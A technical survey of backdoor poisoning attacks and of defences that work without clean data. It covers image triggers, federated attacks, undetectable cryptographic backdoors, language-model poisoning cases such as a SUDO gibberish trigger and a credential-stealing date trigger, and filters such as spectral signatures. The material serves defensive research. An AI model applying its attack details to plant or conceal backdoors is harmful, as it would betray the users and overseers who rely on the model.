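# Defending against backdoors from poisoned training data when no clean data is available

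## How poisoned data creates a backdoor, and what the defender lacks

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model by tampering with the data or updates it learns from. The model works normally until an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a road-sign classifier that recognised ordinary stop signs but mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the classifier labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

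*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers harvest much of their training data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. To poison that data, an attacker can post altered files and wait for a crawler to collect them. Many defences start from trusted clean data, meaning examples the defender knows are free of tampering. A defender who has none must work from the contaminated data alone. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, call this the most practical setting for a defence but an exceptionally difficult one.

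### How a few altered examples teach a hidden rule

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in the colour values of a picture and returns a probability for each class. Training begins with arbitrary parameters and a set of labelled examples. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, which is large when the network gives the labelled class a low probability. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes over the data the parameters approach

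$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. An honest label and a false one enter this formula in the same way.

CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 in each of ten classes such as frogs, trucks and airplanes. Suppose an attacker takes 500 images (1% of the total) from the nine classes other than airplanes, paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into one corner of each, and relabels them all "airplane". These 500 images are the poisoned examples, and "airplane" is the target label.

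One of the altered pictures shows a frog with a white square in the corner and is labelled "airplane". More than 4,900 other frogs in the training set are labelled correctly, so at first the network classifies this one as a frog from its shape and colour, and the loss on it is high. Examples with a high loss change the parameters most. The white square appears in all 500 altered pictures and hardly any others. If the network learns to treat a white square in that corner as a sign of an airplane, the loss falls on all 500 and rises almost nowhere else. The trained network therefore has the ordinary rules for telling frogs from airplanes and one extra rule that overrides them when the square is present.

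An attacker can create a backdoor with fewer than 500 poisoned examples. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with a black-and-white corner pattern of the same size and found that 75 poisoned examples, 0.15% of the training set, were enough. In face recognition, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) added 57 pictures of people in purple sunglasses to about 600,000 training images. The trained network then identified more than 90% of test faces with the sunglasses as the target person. The attacker did not need to know the network or the rest of the training data.

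Such percentages understate how concentrated the poison is within the target class. Those 600,000 images covered 1,283 people, or roughly 470 each, so the 57 poisoned pictures probably made up about a tenth of the images labelled with the target's name. In the CIFAR-10 example, one in eleven images labelled "airplane" is poisoned.

A backdoor barely reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Gu and colleagues tested an attack on handwritten digits in which the trigger was a single bright pixel, trying all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The backdoored networks misread triggered digits as the target digit at least 99.9% of the time. Their error rate on unaltered digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned data, so a test on ordinary digits would not have revealed the backdoor.

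### Wrong labels and right labels

The CIFAR-10 attack just described is a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. Anyone who looks at the frog can see that it is not an airplane. A clean-label attack keeps the correct labels, so checking them against the images doesn't reveal it.

Turner and colleagues found that the obvious method, painting the square onto real airplanes only, rarely worked. They tried the same approach for each of the ten classes. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded on more than half of the test images for only one class. The network could already recognise the pictures from their content, so learning to use the square would have helped it little during training.

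To fix this, the researchers made the images' content harder for the network to use. They used a separately trained network to find the small change to each original picture that most increased that network's loss, applied the change, and then added the trigger. The result still looks like an airplane to a person. With 75 such images, the attack passed 50% success for half of the classes. Throughout training, the loss on these images stayed high when the researchers removed the trigger, which is good evidence that the network was relying on it.

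Most training programs randomly flip and crop images, which made the method's trigger nearly useless when it was in one corner. Copying the trigger into all four corners made the attack work better than the one-corner version had without flipping and cropping. Later attacks need less knowledge. The clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022) requires only some representative examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in CIFAR-10. Clean-label attacks tend to succeed less often than dirty-label ones, as Huo and Wolter (2025) observe in *NT-ML*.

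### Triggers that add something to the input, and triggers that do not

The white square overwrites nine pixels. A blended trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture instead. Chen and colleagues replaced an image $x$ by

$$\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

where $k$ is the pattern (one of theirs was a Hello Kitty cartoon) and $\alpha$ is a small fraction. With 115 poisoned examples this succeeded more than 80% of the time. The attacker is also free to use a fainter trigger in the training data than at test time. Turner and colleagues trained on a barely visible corner pattern and then tested with the same pattern at full strength. Wherever the faint version had worked on over 20% of images, the strong one worked on essentially all of them. A defender who searches the training set may therefore be looking for something much weaker than what the finished model will meet.

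For these additive triggers, the trigger norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, so the nine-pixel white square changes at most 27 values by at most 1 each, giving a norm of at most $\sqrt{27}$, about 5.2. A blend with $\alpha = 0.2$ can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.2 each, giving a norm of up to $0.2\sqrt{3072}$, about 11.1. A pattern that people overlook can therefore have about twice the norm of a clearly visible square, which matters for defences that guarantee protection only up to a given norm.

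Other triggers have no fixed pattern. *WaNet* (2021) bends the image slightly with a smooth warping field, a distortion that networks detect well but people tend to miss. The resulting change in pixel values depends on the image. Physical objects used as triggers also vary in appearance, since a pair of glasses looks different from every angle and in every light. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports tests of seven objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. The attacks could be highly successful, but this depended a good deal on the object's position on the face. Distances between pixel values cannot measure changes to text. There, the trigger may be a phrase, or a writing style with no particular word for a filter to search for.

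The running example is an easy case for the defender. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark, tests 16 defences against 12 attacks. Most of the defences worked well against the BadNets patch, but the blended trigger, which is almost as old, still caused problems for most of them.

### Who controls what

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three cases: a user takes someone else's dataset, computing platform or finished model. The defender controls training only in the first case, where the attacker can alter the data before release but can do nothing afterwards. The defender may discard examples, change the network or the training procedure, and inspect inputs at test time. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) states the usual assumptions for a single trainer, who has full control of training but has no additional samples,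 has no prior knowledge of the backdoor, and does not know whether the data contain one.

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of proposed parameter changes. The server combines the updates, in the simplest case by averaging them, and starts another round. It never sees the data. A malicious participant controls its own examples, its labels and, most importantly, the update itself, which need not come from any training. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, alone or in coordination with others.

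This gives the attacker far more influence than altered examples do. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) shows that a single participant can replace the joint model with one that is equally accurate on the main task but contains a backdoor. The paper demonstrates this on CIFAR-10 and on next-word prediction with text from Reddit. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that protects privacy by masking each update before it leaves the participant, also prevents the server from screening updates one by one. However, Goldblum and colleagues note that each attacker holds only a small part of the data and does not know what the other participants hold.

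In both settings the defender has to assume a limit on how much the attacker can change. This limit, called the poison budget, is measured in number of examples, size of change or number of participants. For the CIFAR-10 attack, a defender who guessed exactly right would set it at 500 examples.

### What trusted clean data would be for

Defenders can use clean data to calibrate a detector. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean examples and ran it over a training set of 50,000 images that contained 100 dirty-label poisoned ones. Among the 300 or so images with the highest loss, they found about 20 poisoned ones, where a random 300 would contain fewer than one. That is a strong signal from a crude method, but removing those 20 would leave 80, and 75 had been enough to plant the backdoor. *SCR*, a detection method from November 2026, still assumes a small set of labelled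 clean samples, even though it also assumes the defender has full access to the data and full control of training.

The defender can also use clean data to repair a model. After training as usual, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model, training it a little further on clean examples so that the extra rule fades. The fine-tuning defences in *BackdoorBench* use clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Huo and Wolter use 1%. The amount strongly affects the published results. *TARE* (2026) reports that, with the network, poisoning and repair method held fixed, the accuracy lost to repair varied by four percentage points as the amount of clean data changed.

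The same paper corrects a mistake in its own vision experiments. Because of a shared random seed, the defender's clean set contained exactly the images that the attacker had poisoned, now with their correct labels, and no real defender has clean data that good.

Defenders also use clean data to check that the model still performs its normal task after a repair. This check cannot show that the backdoor is gone, because clean examples do not contain the trigger.

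A defender without clean data could try to collect some. According to *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), a clean set smaller than 1% of the dataset can be enough for an effective defence, but the performance of such defences is sensitive to the set's purity. A defender who drew 500 images at random from the poisoned CIFAR-10 would pick up five poisoned ones on average and would avoid them entirely less than 1% of the time. Checking 500 images by hand is feasible and would expose the mislabelled frogs, but it would not expose clean-label poison, which attackers design to pass this check. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, argue that a defence should not rely on a clean reference set because of the vetting it requires. They also ask that a defence not reduce accuracy when the data are clean, which is fair because the defender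 does not know whether the data are poisoned.

### How researchers measure success

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, *BackdoorBench* gives 93.65% for a common network that nobody has attacked, and a defence that ends far below that figure has done damage of its own. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues define it as

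$$\Pr\big[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\big|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

where $T$ applies the trigger. The condition on the right leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, of which 9,000 are not airplanes, so one percentage point stands for 90 images. Some papers drop the condition; the formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, covers every test image. On that count a perfectly innocent ten-class model scores about 10%, because it correctly calls airplanes airplanes.

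Even when the attack success rate is low, the model may misclassify triggered images, for example by labelling a frog as a truck. *BackdoorBench* therefore adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. Some defences also issue certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated budget could have changed a given prediction. These defences are measured by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the defence certifies for that budget.

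The table lists the defences in the order a defender would apply them. When the data stay with the participants, the defences in the federated rows replace the earlier ones.

| Stage | What the defender does | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Filters out examples that look like outliers | Single trainer |
| During training | Changes the procedure so that the network does not learn the trigger | Single trainer |
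| During training | Trains the network to keep its answer under small changes to the input | Single trainer |
| Training and prediction | Adds noise to the training data, trains many models and lets them vote | Single trainer |
| Training and prediction | Lets models trained on separate parts of the data vote, or bounds the effect of poison on the training run | Single trainer |
| Each federated round | Combines updates by a robust aggregation rule, which limits the effect of a minority of arbitrary ones | Federated |
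| Each federated round | Adds further limits against backdoors that pass the aggregation rule | Federated |
| After training | Checks whether a backdoor remains | Both |

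## Choosing an assumption and a poison budget

A defender without trusted clean data has to recognise poisoned examples by some property that clean examples lack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no such property exists in general. The defender must therefore assume something about the data or the attack, and must also decide how much poisoned data to allow for.

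### Why no detector works on every dataset

Many defences borrow from robust statistics, which deals with contaminated measurements. Statisticians know something about the clean points, for instance that they roughly follow a bell curve, and look for points that do not fit. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images. A large set of photographs contains many patterns that each occur in a few pictures and help predict a label, and a trigger is another such pattern.

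Khaddaj and colleagues generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, leaving the label "cat" in place. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". Hats already occur in ImageNet, though rarely, so a detector that flagged the pasted hats might also flag genuine photographs of cats in hats.

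Natural features can act like backdoor triggers even when no one has poisoned the data. In unmodified ImageNet, tennis balls predict the class "tennis ball" so well that pasting one into a test picture can change the model's prediction. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. A detector that removed every example with a trigger-like pattern would remove many of the pictures the model learns these classes from.

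Suppose an attacker pastes hats onto photos of cats, and a photographer who likes cats in hats happens to produce exactly the same files. A detector given only the files must return the same result for both datasets, so it is wrong about one of them. No detector can therefore work on every dataset against every trigger.

The argument rules out much less than it may seem to. A defender may know where the examples came from, or may be willing to assume that attacks have a certain form. The hat example also doesn't show that every real attack resembles a natural feature. A white square in the same corner of 500 pictures from nine classes, all labelled "airplane", is much more unusual than a pair of antlers. Finally, the argument applies only to detection, and a defender can try to make predictions safe without deciding which examples are poisoned.

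### Four assumptions and the attacks that break them

Khaddaj and colleagues found four kinds of assumption in existing defences, often unstated.

Many filters rely on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in representation space. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records each example's internal activations as a vector, and looks for outliers. This works against a broad range of attacks, but an attacker who expects it can craft poisoned examples whose representations overlap with the clean ones.

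Other defences assume something about the trigger itself, usually that it is small. An attacker can violate this assumption with almost no effort, since a faint blended pattern can have a larger norm than the white square. A hat used as a trigger also has a large norm, yet it looks ordinary.

A defender can assume that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones, whatever the trigger looks like. This is plausible when the poisoned example is a frog labelled "airplane". Clean-label attacks can be built to violate the assumption, because their poisoned images are correctly labelled airplanes, which can help the network recognise other airplanes.

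The remaining assumption is that the features a classifier needs are common in the clean data. A feature's support is the number of training examples that contain it. If an attacker can fake 500 examples, a classifier that relied only on features with far more support than that would be safe. Levine and Feizi's certificates depend on such features for their accuracy, but many useful features are rare, such as the markings of an uncommon dog breed. When this assumption fails, the certificates remain valid, but the model becomes less accurate or the defender has to settle for a smaller budget. When any of the other three assumptions fails, the backdoor may survive unnoticed.

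Khaddaj and colleagues propose a fifth assumption for their detector, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. An advantage of this assumption is that an attacker who weakens the trigger to evade the detector also weakens the backdoor. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better trigger.

### What the proofs of undetectability cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors escape every practical test, even when the inspector has the finished model. They consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. In one construction, the company uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The model behaves normally unless slight changes to the input encode a valid signature.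 An inspector who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the honest version, because that would require forging a signature.

Their other constructions stay hidden even from an inspector who sees all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Distinguishing these from honestly generated ones would require solving problems cryptographers believe are intractable. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features (which pass the input through a layer of random functions and train only what comes after) and networks with a single hidden layer of random units.

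Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to deep networks and drop the limit on the inspector's computing power. Their networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into a smaller number $m$.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.

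The trainer chooses the random matrix together with a secret vector $z$, so that adding $z$ to any input hardly changes the output. The statistical distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, so when the compression is strong, no test can tell them apart much better than guessing. This backdoor makes the network give two distant inputs nearly the same output, whereas the white square forces a chosen label.

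In all the backdoor constructions that withstand inspection of the weights, the attacker trains the model and leaves the training data untouched. These constructions don't threaten someone who trains their own model on poisoned data and draws the random numbers themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, and cite outlier filters as the reason. Outlier filters are weak support for that claim, because they work only when the representations of poisoned and clean examples separate.

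*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a firmer answer for dirty-label attacks. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggered, and the rule influences training only through the labels of the poisoned data. If training plants the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from those labelled examples, so a defender with an equally large labelled sample can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore cannot enter a model this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret turned the rule into a cryptographically hard learning problem.

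The difficulty for a defender without trusted data is that they have no "labelled sample", meaning inputs already marked as triggered or not triggered. Kaneko's proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover poisoned inputs that an attacker optimises against a secret key. So the problem illustrated by the hats, rather than the cryptography, remains the main obstacle for a single trainer. The cryptographic results are a greater concern in federated learning, where a Byzantine participant whose update replaces the joint model sets the model's parameters directly. This participant is much closer to the malicious trainer in the cryptographic papers.

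### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to hand washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs.

Take a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, draw a random number $u$ and evaluate

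$$C(x,+,y) = P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The two copies of $u$ cancel. Each of the three calls to $P$ is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with fresh values of $u$ and taking the most common answer shrinks the error exponentially with the number of repetitions. An attacker would gain almost nothing by corrupting $P$ on exactly the pair $(x,y)$, because $C$ hardly ever calls $P$ on that pair.

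The same idea protects a model when the true labels are structured enough that the label of one input can be computed from the labels of other, random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for three classes of function. If the labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of real-valued inputs, their methods can correct one prediction at a time. If the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, they can produce an entire clean model. Fourier-heavy functions are largely described by a modest number of parity checks, each of which tests whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The methods need only query access to the model, and they work even on backdoors that are cryptographically undetectable.

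This method relies on an assumption about the task rather than the attack. Nobody knows how to tell whether a picture shows a frog from a network's outputs on unrelated random pictures, so the method does not yet apply to CIFAR-10. The model must also be accurate on average, and some of the constructions use correctly labelled samples, which are in effect trusted clean data.

Whether a defence exists can depend on the task. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that, if the defender may refuse suspicious inputs, a defence exists against every attacker for tasks of bounded VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a family of rules is). They also describe a result by Christiano and colleagues, in a different model of attack, that no efficient defence exists for the much more flexible class of all polynomial-size circuits.

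### Setting a budget in numbers

The poison budget is different from the effective minimum, which is the least poison that still plants a working backdoor. The effective minimum determines how thorough a filter has to be.

The budget depends on the attacker's access to the data, which can be very cheap for web data. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives a cost of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. But not everything an attacker posts reaches the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed HalfLife, a method for estimating how much malicious content survives web crawling and data curation, and applied it to text posted through public discussion interfaces. If an attacker could post 10,000 comments and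 5% of them survived, the budget would be 500 documents.

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) helps estimate the minimum number of poisoned images needed for an effective attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker in these tests used a BadNets trigger and chose the images to poison with some care. With no defence, the attack success rate was 98.4% with 500 poisoned images, 96.7% with 250, 93.6% with 100 and 91.8% with 50. A filter that finds 90% of 500 poisoned images would still leave 50, the number that gave a 91.8% success rate in these tests.

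An attacker can also make up for fewer poisoned examples with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out this exchange exactly for a very small model, a single artificial neuron with a quadratic term. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned fraction of the class under attack and $\alpha$ the trigger strength that a given success rate requires. For small $\pi$,

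$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(fixed features)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(learned features)}.$$

With fixed features, an attacker who cuts the poison by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, a trigger about 3.2 times as strong is enough. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image datasets, feature learning also lowered the required strength at every poison fraction. A defender who uses a linear model to estimate what an attacker needs will therefore underestimate the danger.

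### Why a percentage can mislead

Researchers used to state poison budgets for language models as a share of the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share was the wrong quantity for the attacks they tested. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the standard runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest.

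The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. One hundred documents were too few at every model size, but with 250 the increase passed 200 at every size by the end of training.

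Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If an attack required the same percentage at every model size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents, more than twenty times the actual number. The same pattern held when the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

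Earlier work on image models hinted at this. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in a training set of 50,000 examples and in one of 3 million. With 75 poisoned examples, the attack still worked in a set of one million but weakened at two million, so dilution does matter when the number of poisoned examples is near the minimum the attack needs.

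Anthropic cautioned that the finding might not extend to larger models or more harmful behaviour. Later studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs can stay constant as the dataset grows but differ widely between behaviours. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues fine-tuned a model to steal a user's credentials through a hidden command once the system date reached a chosen year. Across 161 runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Close to that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

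*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder task. The backdoor had to make a model run an attacker's script and survive several stages of clean training after the poisoned one. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens left a backdoor that fired on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. A defender who assumed that every attack needs 250 documents would misjudge both of these attacks.

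The number of poisoned samples does not always determine an attack's strength, either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that passes a sentiment to a model through answers written by another model. Using 2,000 poisoned samples with 3,000 clean ones was as potent as using 4,000 with 6,000, so the attack's strength depended on the poisoned share of the data, which was 40% in both cases, rather than on the count.

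Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

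Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists alone, the name and the task always occur together, so training attributes the behaviour to the task. The clean lists show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the only explanation. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a=50$, $c=1500$ and $q=1$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L \approx 0.03$ alone and $L \approx 0.76$ with 100,000 clean ones. As clean data of the same kind become plentiful, the last term vanishes and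 only $n_p$ matters, which is consistent with the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues report. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis. It does not explain why, in some of their runs, enough poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

The experiment implies that training a trial model on a suspicious batch alone may reveal nothing, even when the batch plants a backdoor once it is combined with the rest of the data. The trial therefore has to include the clean-looking examples that will be used alongside the batch in training. The poison budget is best written as a count, which the defender can convert to a percentage for each dataset. Five hundred poisoned images are 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set but 0.01% of a dataset a hundred times as large.

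## Filtering the training set without a clean reference

A defender who has chosen a poison budget can try to find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain on the rest. Without a clean reference, the defender can only compare training examples with one another. Most such filters rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in representation space.

### The spectral signatures procedure

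A network that labels a frog with a white square "airplane" needs an internal signal from the square that outweighs everything it has learned about frogs. Real airplanes do not produce this signal. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this difference:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take one class at a time, run its examples $x_i$ through the network and record each one's representation $R(x_i)$ at a late layer.
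3. Subtract the class's mean representation $\bar R$ from each.
4. Find the top singular vector $v$ of the centred representations, which is the direction in which they vary most.
5. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples from every class, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned examples, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

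The procedure uses the direction of greatest variation because a group of poisoned examples far from the clean ones increases the variation within the class along the line between the two groups. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned pictures of cars to the cat class, the top singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884. Neither the same calculation on raw pixels nor the length of each representation revealed the poison.

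The filter provably works if the two groups are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If the group means $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\mu_{\text{poison}}$ satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

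then some threshold on the score has less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones below it. In the running example, 500 of the 5,500 images labelled "airplane" are poisoned, so $\varepsilon = 1/11$ and the means must be at least $\sqrt{66}\,\sigma$, or about $8.1\sigma$, apart. With only 50 poisoned images the required distance is about $24.6\sigma$, so small attacks are much harder to catch.

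Even when the condition holds, up to one in eleven of the 500 poisoned images, about 45, can score below the threshold. That is close to the 50 images that gave a 91.8% success rate in the tests described earlier. The defender also can't check the condition, because computing the two means requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

The filter performed better in experiments than the lemma guarantees. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class, using a single pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. Before filtering, the attack success rate ranged from 74% to 99.9%. The filter often removed every poisoned image, and in the worst run it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the success rate was within 1.5 percentage points of the error rate of a network trained without poisoned data. When they merged cats and dogs into a more varied class called "pets", the filter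 removed every poisoned car image with that label.

### What the filter discards on CIFAR-10

Suppose the defender in the running example correctly guesses that the budget is 500. The filter then removes the 750 highest-scoring images labelled "airplane". Even if these include all 500 poisoned images, the other 250 are clean. The defender doesn't know that "airplane" is the target, so the filter removes 750 images from each of the ten classes. This comes to 7,500 images, or 15% of the training set, and at least 7,000 of them are clean.

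Guessing the wrong budget makes the results worse. With a budget of 100, the filter removes only 150 images per class and leaves at least 350 poisoned ones, while with a budget of 1,000 it discards 15,000 images across all classes.

In a class without poison, the filter tends to discard the least typical images. The direction of greatest variation in such a class reflects ordinary differences between pictures, and the least typical pictures get the highest scores. An airplane photographed from an odd angle is therefore more likely to be removed than one in profile. In eight tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, the filter lowered clean accuracy by between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points. Because clean accuracy is an average over all clean test images, it can hide a larger loss on rare kinds of image.

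### Clustering the activations

Activation clustering starts from the same representations but divides each class into two groups instead of ranking its examples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the activations of the last hidden layer, compress them to ten dimensions and apply k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with two clusters. The algorithm always returns two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender needs a way to judge them. The paper offers three:

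- **Relative size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious. This test requires an assumed maximum poison share.
- **Silhouette score.** This standard measure shows how well two clusters fit the data. The test needs a threshold, and the paper suggests one between 0.10 and 0.15. It also assumes that poisoned examples are the minority in the class.
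- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. Clean examples mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. This test needs no poison rate but costs another training run.

In early tests with 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It made no errors on a set of road signs and a set of film reviews. However, all these attacks poisoned at least 10% of the target class, and the backdoors were easy to separate.

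The silhouette test had little margin even there. Clean classes scored up to 0.11, while two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a harder test using triggers that work on networks nobody has attacked. Scores for clean image sets overlapped with those for sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that clean and triggered images also do not separate well under the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10.

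### Correcting for the natural spread of clean data

The top singular vector points towards the poison only if the poison causes more variation than anything else in the class. With few poisoned examples, natural variation is larger and the filter uses the wrong direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with 125 single-pixel poisoned images of trucks labelled "deer". The attack success rate rose from 62.7% without any defence to 83.4% after the spectral signatures filter and retraining, because the filter had removed clean deer images and kept the poisoned ones.

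SPECTRE keeps the overall procedure and changes the scoring. It first chooses a smaller number of directions and projects the representations onto them. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples and uses them to whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. A small group of poisoned examples that was hidden in a direction of low variation now stands out.

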